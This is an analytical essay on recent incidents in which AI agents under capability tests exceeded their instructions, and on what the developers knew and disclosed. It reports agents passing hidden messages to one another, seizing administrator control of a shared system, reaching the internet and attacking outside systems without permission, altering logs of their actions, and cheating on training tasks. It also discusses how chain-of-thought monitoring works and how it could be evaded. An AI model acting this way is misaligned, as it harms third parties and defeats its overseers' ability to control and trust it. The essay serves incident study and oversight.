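This makes an admission much more informative than silence. Suppose that half of a group of agents recognise that an act is out of bounds, and 60 percent of those write it down. Of the other half, 2 percent write the same thing, though it plays no part in their decision. There is then a 97 percent chance that an agent that writes the admission recognised the problem, and still a 29 percent chance that one that doesn't write it did. METR's counts of agents that expressed doubts therefore probably understate how many recognised a problem.

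What an agent writes is better evidence of what information it has processed than of why it acts. If it writes that the user authorised only one server, it has evidently processed that information. But if it writes that it will continue because other agents are doing so, that may be the cause of its behaviour or just a plausible justification for something it was going to do anyway. The models in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* produced many such justifications.

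The value of an agent's reasoning as evidence also depends on who the agent expects to read it, as with company memos. If a developer rewarded models for innocent-looking reasoning, it might teach them to leave out anything incriminating. OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. METR noticed that the agents worked hard to alter the records of their actions but showed no interest in altering their reasoning, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to look at it. Their reasoning is better evidence for that reason, as Mark Forkner's private messages were.

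### What the developers knew

The same question applies to the organisations that ran the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI gives the details in its own report.

In May, agents in training began leaving notes for one another in a shared system, and around 26 May an internal team saw one of them using these messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were again exchanging messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. The agents' activity crashed the shared system on 4 July, and the next day staff discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the system offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and resumed testing on 7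 July. By the end of 8 July, the agents had set up a new message board.

OpenAI's staff found a problem, fixed the part they understood and carried on, much as NASA did with the O-rings. They closed the routes the agents had used but didn't change the agents' tendency to look for new ones. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for responding to incidents didn't see the significance of the messages between agents at the time, although some of its staff had known about them for weeks. That could be an honest error made worse by structural secrecy of the kind Vaughan found at NASA. OpenAI also had a commercial interest in finishing its tests quickly, but these events don't show whether this affected anyone's judgment.

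OpenAI had also unintentionally trained some of the behaviour into its models. One agent, asked to recreate a piece of software, got access to the original, copied it and received a reward. OpenAI later reviewed the chains of thought from training and found that cheating had become more common as training went on. Much of this evidence existed before the attack. OpenAI had millions of records to search, so its failure to find the evidence earlier wasn't necessarily strategic ignorance, but it found the evidence once it had a reason to look.

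The impossible tasks were partly a mistake in the test. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. ExploitGym's creators had already said that some tasks might be impossible.

All three organisations had removed some of the usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. In later experiments, OpenAI found that adding ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could make its agents over 100 times less likely to attack systems outside the task. This suggests that clear limits can help a great deal, even though the instruction in MIRI's figures didn't. Anthropic also thinks its models might not have gone online if the prompt had specified which systems were off limits.

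Anthropic's failure looks most like an ordinary setup mistake, since neither it nor Irregular knew the test machines were connected to the internet. But the earliest incidents dated from April, and Anthropic acknowledged that better monitoring or a closer reading of its records could have revealed the problem sooner. AISI allowed internet access on purpose. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and it admitted it didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. Earlier safe tests may have reassured it, as safe flights reassured NASA.

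Once they knew what had happened, all three disclosed it much faster than Boeing disclosed its broken alert.

| Organisation | When the incidents happened | When it identified them | When it told the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
| AISI | 25–28 July | 28 July | August |

OpenAI had less choice about disclosing than the dates suggest, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July and was already investigating when OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI described the earlier warnings in August. Anthropic could more easily have kept quiet, because the two affected organisations it had managed to reach hadn't noticed anything. By then, though, OpenAI's disclosure had made other developers' tests an obvious thing to ask about.

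These disclosures give developers published evidence that an agent facing an impossible task may knowingly go beyond its instructions. If a developer now gives a more capable agent such a task and unguarded internet access, any resulting harm will be much harder to call an honest error.
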